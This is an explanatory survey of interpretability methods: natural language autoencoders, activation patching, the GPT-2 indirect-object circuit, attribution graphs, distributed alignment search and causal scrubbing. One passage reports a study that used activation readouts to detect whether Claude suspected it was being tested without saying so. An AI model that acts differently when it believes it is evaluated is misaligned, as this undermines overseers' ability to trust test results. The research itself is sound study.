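Natural language autoencoders need no questions or correct answers. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few lines of English. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the English back into an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic for its Claude models and introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

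A good reconstruction does not make the English description true, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the text only has to identify the activation, much as a shelf mark can lead a librarian to a book without describing its contents. Some evidence for this comes from Slava Chalnev, who invented the method independently and whose work is cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Chalnev's texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

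A verbaliser's statements about the input are the easiest to check. For example, it may name a king who never appears in the passage about a historical dynasty that the model is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a verbaliser's descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring words. Statements about the model's reasoning are harder to check. If a description mentions dogs while the model is processing a recipe, that is probably a mistake, but *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, does not classify this as false, because the computation might conceivably involve dogs.

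*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks claims one at a time by reversing each one in the text and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If it becomes much worse, the reconstructor relied on the claim, but the claim may still be false. In one case in the paper, the reconstruction depended on wording whose content was false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also intervened in the model. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the second line ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

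This shows that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model had already planned to write "rabbit", because adding "mouse" might have changed the ending whatever was there before. In another of these experiments, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a text altered the model's choices, but Šekrst and Geld similarly suggest that the edit may have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt.

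Šekrst and Geld describe an earlier experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The edit supplied only the state, and the model still had to find its capital, so we learn more from this result about how the model used the feature than we learn from "mouse" about the couplet.

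The distinction matters most when the texts seem to reveal what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested without saying so. These signs were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern, so these checks do not establish that the activations represent a belief about being tested.

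### What observation is good for

Observation alone can refute some claims. Huang and colleagues showed that many labels were wrong about when neurons respond, just by running the model on new sentences. Elazar and colleagues point out that if a probe predicts a property no better than guessing, the model cannot be using that property. This holds only for information in a form the probe can read, since a linear probe misses anything present only in a more complicated form.

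Observation can also be enough for detection. A company that wants a warning whenever a model is about to refuse a request needs a probe that predicts refusals accurately, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. But the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies refusal in its training examples, so it has to be accurate on the kinds of request the company will receive.

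Reading activations is mainly useful for suggesting what to test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. One of these prompts mentioned vodka, and when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The texts also led them to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

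## How do ablation and patching test a claim about one part of a model?

A researcher tests whether part of a model does a particular job by changing that part's activation and checking whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Forcing h₁ to zero in the temperature network was an ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Copying a stored sum from one run of an adding network into another was activation patching. We could work out the correct result by hand because those networks were small. In a language model, the meaning of the result depends on what the researcher chooses to change, what they replace it with and how they measure the effect.

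### Turning a claim into a prediction

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Suppose someone claims that the neurons in one layer tell the rest of the model which landmark the sentence is about. A test could go as follows:

1. Derive a prediction. If these neurons are given the values they take for the Louvre, the answer should move from "Rome" towards "Paris".
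2. Choose two inputs that differ only in the relevant respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
3. Choose a measure of the output, such as the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris".
4. Run the model on the Louvre sentence and save the neurons' activations.
5. Run the model on the Colosseum sentence, overwrite the same neurons with the saved values and let the later layers compute as usual.
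6. Compare the result with the unaltered run and with a control.

As a control, Barez and colleagues recommend intervening on a random set of components of the same size. If intervening on random neurons changes the answer to "Paris" just as often, the neurons in the claim are not special.

The choice of inputs determines what the test can find. Replacing an English sentence about the Colosseum with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate the parts of the model that represent the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would locate the parts that select which fact to recall. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that identify the leader, but not components that make the answer a country, because those components do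 the same thing in both sentences. A component can therefore be essential to a task but have no effect in a particular test.

The result of a patching experiment also depends on how its effect is measured. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The ratio between two words' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to measure this difference, because components add to logits fairly directly. Probability is a less consistent measure, since adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is cruder still, because it ignores any change too small to alter the top answer. But the logit difference can mislead if a patch damages the model and lowers the wrong answer's logit. The difference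 then improves even though the model is no better at finding the right answer, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

### What to put in place of an activation

An ablation replaces a component's value with another. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average value over many inputs, and resampled ablation uses its value on some other input.

Suppose a component outputs 99 for half of all inputs and 101 for the rest, and the next step subtracts 100 to get −1 or 1. Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0, so the next step gets −100, which never occurs in normal use. The model's output may then go badly wrong even if the model barely uses the distinction between 99 and 101. Mean ablation sets the component's output to 100, so the next step gets 0. This removes the distinction but keeps the part that never varies. Resampling uses the component's output from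 a randomly chosen input, so the next step gets a normal value of −1 or 1. Half the time this is the value that was already there, so the researcher has to average over many samples.

The average also depends on the inputs used to compute it. If every input contains a repeated name, a component that signals that a name is repeated will have the same value on all of them, and mean ablation will leave the signal in place.

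Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between paired inputs in most situations, because it changes one thing and controls for the rest. It also tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces. An older method created the second input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the words of the first. Its results are very sensitive to the amount of noise, and with slightly less, a model could still find the right answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that different corruption methods and output measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model. They recommend replacing words with similar ones instead of adding noise.

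### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Patching can go in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising and noising. Here the Colosseum sentence is the clean input and the Louvre sentence is the corrupted one. In denoising, a researcher copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether it restores the answer "Rome". In noising, the researcher copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the model stops answering "Rome".

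The usual measure of restoration is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the corrupted run with one clean activation. Recovery is then

(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75

The patch closes three quarters of the gap. In the other direction, if a corrupted activation lowers the clean run's score from 3 to 1, it removes (3 − 1)/4, or half, of the gap. Barez and colleagues warn that recovery is hard to interpret when the clean and corrupted scores are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. Recovery can also fall outside 0 to 1, as it would in the example if the patched score were 5, giving a recovery of 1.5.

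A recovery of 0.75 does not mean that the component does three quarters of the work, and the recoveries of different components need not add up to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with an example in which two components, A and B, feed into a third. Both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. In one version of the model, the third component needs both A and B (AND). In another, it needs either of them (OR).

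| Patch | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone in the corrupted run | No effect | Restores the answer |
| Break A alone in the clean run | Breaks the answer | No effect |

The same goes for B. Someone who only tries to restore the answer will miss both components under AND, and someone who only tries to break it will miss both under OR. Trying both avoids this.

A restored activation also contains the results of earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, one of the units in an attention layer that copy information between words, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron in a run on random words fully recovers the answer. The head is just as necessary, but restoring it alone does nothing because the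 word "Peace" is still missing. High recovery at a late component therefore shows that the information needed for the answer has reached it, but not that the component computed that information.

### Following one connection at a time

An ordinary patch affects everything after the patched component. Path patching changes only what one chosen receiver gets from that component. Suppose B = 3A and the output is 2A + B. If A is 1, the output is 5. Setting A to 0 everywhere lowers the output by 5, but changing only what B receives lowers it by 3, and changing only the direct connection lowers it by 2. Mediation analysis separates indirect and direct effects in the same way, and path patching applies that split to a single connection.

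Large models have too many connections to test them all individually. A gradient can estimate every effect at once:

effect ≈ (derivative of the measure with respect to the activation) × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

Barez and colleagues explain that this method, edge attribution patching, needs one run on the clean input, one on the corrupted input and one backward calculation, however many connections there are. The estimate assumes that the derivative is constant between the two activations. It can therefore be zero when the real effect is large, as with the tiny network whose output rises and then stays flat. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduces a version that, like integrated gradients, averages the derivative over the values in between. The circuits found with this version reproduced the models' behaviour better than those from the simpler estimate, even though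 both sets overlapped heavily with circuits that researchers had found by direct intervention.

These estimates are useful for choosing what to test, but they cannot replace the test. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, built a tool for image classifiers that separates these steps. It scores each component by its activation times the derivative of the output, which estimates the effect of zero ablation. The user forms a hypothesis from the scores, changes the component's activation and runs the model again. In one example, a medical classifier misdiagnosed a picture of a melanoma with the word "regular" over it. The component with the highest score responded to text in images. Setting it to zero restored the correct diagnosis, as one would expect if the text had caused the mistake.

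Labarta and colleagues also asked eight machine learning researchers and engineers to find and fix two faults in another image model. All eight corrected both faults, even when they had not identified the fault or the component responsible. Repairing an output by trial and error is easier than explaining it, so a successful repair is better evidence for an explanation if the researcher predicted that it would work.

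### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues turn three common claims about components into formulas. Let S be the set of components, B the behaviour, and M a score for how well the model performs B, averaged over many inputs.

Necessity = 1 − M(with S replaced) / M(full model)

Sufficiency = M(with everything except S replaced) / M(full model)

Specificity = |effect of replacing S on B| / sum of |effect of replacing S| over B and the control behaviours

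Suppose the full model scores 4 on behaviour B. Replacing S lowers the score to 1, so necessity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Keeping S and replacing everything else gives a score of 2, so sufficiency is 2/4 = 0.5. If replacing S also changes the score by 1 on each of two control behaviours, specificity is 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6.

These ratios make sense only if a score of zero means the behaviour is absent. On a yes/no task, a model that falls from 100% accuracy to guessing still scores 50%, so the formula gives a necessity of 0.5 even though the ability is gone. Specificity depends on the researcher's choice of control behaviours, whose scores need to be on comparable scales.

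"Sufficient" also has two meanings. Heimersheim and Nanda call an activation sufficient if copying it into a corrupted run restores the answer. Barez and colleagues' formula is stricter, because the components in S have to compute their own activations while everything else is replaced. The "Nobel Peace" neuron is sufficient in the first sense but would score near zero on the formula, because without the attention head it never receives "Nobel". According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

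### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied these methods to a complete task. GPT-2 small has to supply the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one that remains.

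Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On average, the model gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name's, and the correct name's logit was higher 99.3% of the time. For the corrupted sentences, they used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no single plausible answer.

They started at the output and worked backwards. Path patching first showed which attention heads directly affected the final scores, then which earlier heads affected those, and so on. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven groups:

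| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | At the second "John", use that copied information to produce the same signal |
| S-inhibition | At the end of the sentence, use the signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
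| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the main name movers are missing |

Each role is a separate claim, and some have better evidence than others. To test whether the name movers copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

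In a more elaborate test, Wang and colleagues examined whether the signal that "John" is repeated consists of the name itself or the position where it first appeared. When they patched in the duplicate token and induction heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of that fall. These heads therefore mostly pass on where the name occurred. Without the second set of sentences, the researchers could have concluded only that the heads matter.

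They then tested the whole circuit in three ways. The first was for *faithfulness*, meaning whether the circuit can do the task without the other heads. They replaced every other head's output with its average over the corrupted sentences, computed separately for each template to keep the grammar the same. They avoided zero ablation because it had given noisy results. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance, a sufficiency of 0.87 by Barez and colleagues' formula.

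That figure depends on the neurons as well as the heads, because Wang and colleagues left all the layers of neurons in place. The model cannot do the task if all the neuron layers after the first are removed, but the researchers did not work out what the neurons contribute.

The second test was *completeness*, or whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and either is enough. One of them alone will be perfectly faithful, but an account that mentions only that one leaves out half of the mechanism. Removing it from the model exposes the omission, because the model can still do the task. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the average logit differences F:

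incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This number should be small for every K, but there are too many to try them all. It was small when they removed random heads or a whole group. When they searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time, the number reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. With those heads removed, the circuit and the model behaved very differently, so the account was missing something important.

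The third test was *minimality*, or whether every head in the circuit contributes. For each head v, they looked for a set K whose removal would make v matter:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This rules out heads that have no effect on the score, but 1% is a low threshold.

A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, shows why faithfulness is not enough. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's. But removing random heads or whole groups from both the small circuit and the model showed that the small circuit was incomplete. Wang and colleagues had found the backup heads in a similar way, by removing all the name movers. This should have ruined the answer if those heads were necessary, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

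If this account is right that the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that named Mary again, such as a remark that Mary had a good day, just before the sentence in which John hands something over. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do in them.

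### Replacing Texas with California

The Dallas experiment, in which a model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, works out the state before naming the capital or has only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

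Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps behind a single output. They first trained 30 million features to replace the model's neurons, because the features are easier to label. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each raised or lowered the others. Extra nodes stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The attention patterns are taken from the original model and stay fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words. They then removed the less important nodes and grouped similar features by hand.

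For the Dallas prompt, the graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". It also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Because the graph described the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis about Claude and tested it in Claude itself. They settled the labels and groups before they measured any effects.

The first tests suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal value. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model output other state capitals. When the features for naming a capital were suppressed, the model output something other than a capital. The two groups therefore had different functions, as the graph predicted. General damage to the model would not explain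 why the errors differed in this way.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the intermediate step directly by swapping one state for another. They ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention. The result shows that the model can use its representation of a state to produce the capital, and that this route can determine the answer. It does not show how much the shortcut normally contributes.

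Lindsey and colleagues used another kind of control when they studied rhyming. In a couplet where "grab it" leads to "rabbit", features for possible rhymes were active at the line break. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green" at each position in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. If the "green" feature simply made the model more likely to write "green", one would expect the intervention to work at other positions too.

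Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and they capture only a small part of what the model does. Some of the checks on internal features also have to succeed, because the researchers hold the features in some layers at fixed values, which guarantees that the direct effects there match the graph. They therefore trust changes in the model's actual output the most.

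*ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers found very similar steps to those in the Dallas result in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from a different company. The steps again went from city to state to capital. These researchers also interpreted the graphs by hand, which *ADAG* tries to automate.

### Turning a spider into an ant

The strongest comparable evidence from 2026 is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues. They ran the same kind of test as the Dallas swap, which was a single example, on many prompts and in three models.

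They also used a simpler method to find the intermediate step, called the Jacobian lens after the matrix of derivatives it uses. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations affects the model's current and later outputs, averaged over a thousand texts. This gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in activation space that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that word.

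To exchange two words, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each word's direction an activation contains, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

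They repeated the test on 50 prompts with a known intermediate step, swapping that step for a random one from the same category. The model's top answer matched the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high given that the swap supplied only the intermediate step and the model had to produce one particular new answer.

The swap might still have supplied the answer, because the direction for "spider" could already contain some of the direction for "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the first swap had worked by supplying the answer, both should have worked at the same depth. Instead, swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%.

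Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the model's representation of a concept. For 90 prompts, they estimated the representation of the intermediate step without using the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied the same concept. They then split this estimate into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they held the word directions at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the word directions.

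Researchers tested specificity by giving the model a passage in Spanish and replacing the direction for the word "Spanish" inside the model with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages, although the name of the language was equally active in both kinds of task. The word direction evidently matters for answering questions about the language but not for writing in it. A probe would not have revealed this difference, because it would have found the language's name in both tasks.

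Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero, while scores for classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

The paper's larger claim is that these directions resemble the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available to conscious thought. The swaps can be informative even if that comparison is wrong. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, an outside reviewer concluded that the method is clearly finding something significant, whether or not it is like a global workspace, but warned against reading too much into explanations made after the fact.

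In a further test, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in prompts that asked different things about a concept, such as a country's capital, language or continent. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that the lens does not find, but the failed swaps do not show which.

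## How is an explanation of the whole computation tested?

Swapping "spider" for "ant" tests one step of a calculation. An explanation of the whole calculation has to identify every step and how the steps depend on each other, so it is a claim that the network runs a particular algorithm. To test that claim, researchers usually write the algorithm as a small model, make matching interventions in the model and the network, and compare the outputs. If the outputs always agree, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that it leaves out most of the detail but still gets the effects of interventions right.

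### Matching an algorithm to a network

The network that computes the gap between two temperatures needs only a small change to return the higher temperature instead. It still stores how much warmer the first is in h₁ and how much warmer the second is in h₂ (or 0 if it isn't warmer), but the output is now

y = ½ (x₁ + x₂ + h₁ + h₂)

For 20 and 17 degrees, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0 and the output is ½ (37 + 3) = 20. At least two algorithms give the same answers as this network for every pair of temperatures:

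- *Compare*: check whether the first temperature is higher. If it is, output the first, and otherwise output the second.
- *Gap*: find the gap between the temperatures, add it to their sum and halve the result.

Together, h₁ and h₂ stand for a yes or a no if the network runs Compare, and for a number if it runs Gap. To find out which it runs, we run the network on (10, 5), where h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, and copy both values into the run on (20, 17). The first temperature is higher in both runs, so Compare predicts that the output will stay at 20. Gap predicts ½ (37 + 5) = 21. The network outputs 21, which is neither temperature, so Compare is wrong. *Causal Abstraction* offers Compare as a valid simplification of an equivalent network, but the swap shows that Compare matches the network only on ordinary runs.

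The formal definition has three parts. The high-level model H is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. The alignment assigns to each variable X a set of activations Π_X in the network N, along with a function that translates their values into a value of X. Finally, for every intervention i on the aligned activations,

τ(N under i) = H under ω(i)

where ω translates the intervention into the terms of H, and τ does the same for the resulting state of the network.

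Nobody can write these translations by hand for a language model, but an interchange intervention makes that unnecessary. The researcher picks a base input b and a source input s, and takes the new value of X and the new activations from the same source:

H(b, with X set to its value on s) = N(b, with Π_X set to its values on s)

Researchers usually compare only the final outputs. This is easier than comparing every intermediate value but a weaker test, because it can't refute a step in the algorithm that has no effect on the output.

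### Right answers and a low score

A real network rarely matches an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's. *Causal Abstraction* notes that this measure is just ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input, because a swap then changes nothing. The test is stricter when the two inputs differ.

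If the temperature network is tested on just two inputs, (20, 17) and (17, 20), there are four ways to choose a base and a source. Compare predicts the right output when the base and source are the same, but in the other two cases it predicts 17 and the network outputs 20. Compare therefore scores 50% and Gap scores 100%, even though Compare's outputs match the network's on every ordinary run. The small true/false network that answered every question correctly but failed six of 32 swaps has an interchange intervention accuracy of 26/32, or about 81%.

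A low score can occur even when the network does its task well. It means that the network does not do the task in the proposed way, or that the researcher has aligned the variables with the wrong activations.

### Finding where a variable is

Choosing the right activations is hard because a variable may not have its own neurons. Suppose two neurons hold p + q and p − q. When p is 4 and q is 1, they hold 5 and 3. To change p to 6 without changing q, a researcher has to set them to 7 and 5. Copying one neuron's value from another run will usually change both p and q. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, p lies along one axis and q along the other, so we can replace either value without changing the other.

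Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns how to turn the axes. It works as follows:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm and a place in the network where it might be.
2. Start with a random rotation R of the activations there.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, rotate both sets of activations, copy some of the rotated coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back and let the network finish.
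4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many such adjustments, measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

In symbols, the new activation is

h = Rᵀ [ m ∘ R h_s + (1 − m) ∘ R h_b ]

where h_s and h_b are the activations on the source and the base, m is 1 for the coordinates that belong to the variable and 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

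In the original version, the researcher had to guess how many coordinates the variable needed. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made the program learn this number too, and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave Alpaca a price range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and an amount, such as $3.50, and told it to answer yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

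Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. They searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers for each algorithm's variables. The table gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy they found and the approximate score with a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Variable in the network | Highest score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
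| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range, for comparison with the amount | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole range | The two bounds as a single item | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check bounds clearly did best. They are compatible, since one is a less detailed version of the other. Where the search succeeded, each variable took up only 5% to 10% of the activation space.

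DAS has 16.8 million adjustable numbers here, so it might find a rotation that gives the right outputs by chance. To check this, Wu and colleagues ran it on the first layer of a network that had the same design but random weights and could not do the task. DAS reached 69%, about the same as always guessing the more common answer. They also found directions that made the random network output "dog" and "give" in place of "yes" and "no", but those alignments scored 0% when the researchers changed the inputs or instructions.

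Alpaca's alignments still worked after the same changes. A rotation that Wu and colleagues had learned with the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on $2.51 to $5.51. For the two-bound algorithm, the score was 0.83 both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False". These results are better evidence than the highest score in the table, because a rotation that fitted the training examples by accident would not be expected to work elsewhere.

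On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the two-bound algorithm still scored 0.71. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that Alpaca checks the bounds even when it gives the wrong answer. They also point out that a low score would not have proved that the variables were missing. DAS could have missed a variable that does not lie along straight directions, and the right algorithm may be one that nobody tested.

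### Causal scrubbing

In the other well-known method, described in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a researcher replaces every activation with one that is equivalent according to the explanation. If the explanation is complete, the model should do its task as well as before.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, illustrates it with a network that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D combines the two results with "or". The third number and component C do not matter. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A should therefore give equivalent activations, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. The procedure then works backwards from the output:

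1. Pick a random reference input.
2. For each component that matters, pick another input at random on which its hypothesised value is the same.
3. For the components that don't matter, pick any input at random.
4. Repeat this for whatever feeds into each component that matters, until the procedure reaches the inputs.
5. Run the network with all these replacements in place at once, and measure how well it performs.

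The result is usually a percentage:

recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

L is the loss, a measure of error. L_original is the loss of the untouched model, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_shuffled is the loss when the correct answers are randomly shuffled. A score of 100% means the replacements did not increase the loss on average.

Redwood Research tried this on a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In their account, two attention heads check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match and that the string starts with an opening one. A third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. When they added a claim about where the two counting heads get their information, the network kept 88% of its performance. It kept 84% when they instead added a similar claim about the third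 head, and 72% when they added both. More detailed explanations allow more replacements (up to 51 different inputs in a single run here), so they are easier to refute.

A popular explanation of induction heads did worse on this test. These heads continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, they raise the score of "Potter". According to the explanation, the head picks out a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In a two-layer model, this recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood Research raised the figure to 86% by revising the explanation so that the head could match three consecutive words, and by adding several other routes for information.

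In a later comment on the post, a co-author wrote that such results had led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. The co-author thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. The co-author also suggested that few others adopted causal scrubbing because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another commenter had used causal scrubbing to check published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and found that they held up quite well. The Alpaca result does not settle the disagreement, because it identifies two steps in a yes-or-no decision but not how the model reads the prices or carries out the comparisons.

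### What the two methods accept and reject

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing can give different results even for the adding network AB, which stores a + b and c. Suppose someone claims that both stored values hold all three numbers, and that the output is the sum of the numbers in the first one. Under causal scrubbing, this claim makes two activations equivalent only if all three numbers are the same, so no replacement changes anything and the false claim scores 100%. An interchange intervention refutes it. If the claim were true, copying the first stored value from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5) would give 15, but AB outputs 14.

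By contrast, causal scrubbing can detect an omission that interchange interventions miss. Suppose someone correctly claims that the first stored value is a + b, but does not say where the network stores c. Interchange interventions on the first value will all give the predicted output, because the researcher leaves the rest of the network alone. Causal scrubbing treats anything the hypothesis leaves out as unimportant, so it may replace the stored 5 with a 6 from another run, which changes the output from 9 to 10.

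The lower-bound algorithm for Alpaca is incomplete in this way. It scored 0.90 without specifying where the model checks the upper bound, while causal scrubbing would require an account of everything that affects the answer. So interchange interventions suit a researcher who understands one variable and wants to know whether changing it has the predicted effect, and causal scrubbing is for a researcher who believes the explanation is complete.

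Causal scrubbing has other weaknesses that Redwood Research acknowledges. It allows a replacement only if the hypothesised values are exactly equal, which is awkward for a continuous quantity such as a temperature gap. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves something out. For example, GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the score of the right name, so an explanation that ignores them and lets random activations take their place may seem to account for more of the performance than it does. Like any method that swaps activations, causal scrubbing cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data.

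### Networks with known algorithms

To check whether these methods give correct results, researchers need networks whose algorithm they already know. One way to get such a network is to set its weights by hand. *Causal Abstraction* describes a network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. Its hand-set weights make four neurons compare the first pair and four others compare the second. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to swap the result of one comparison and 531,441 ways to swap both. The paper provides a program that confirms that the network and the algorithm agree.

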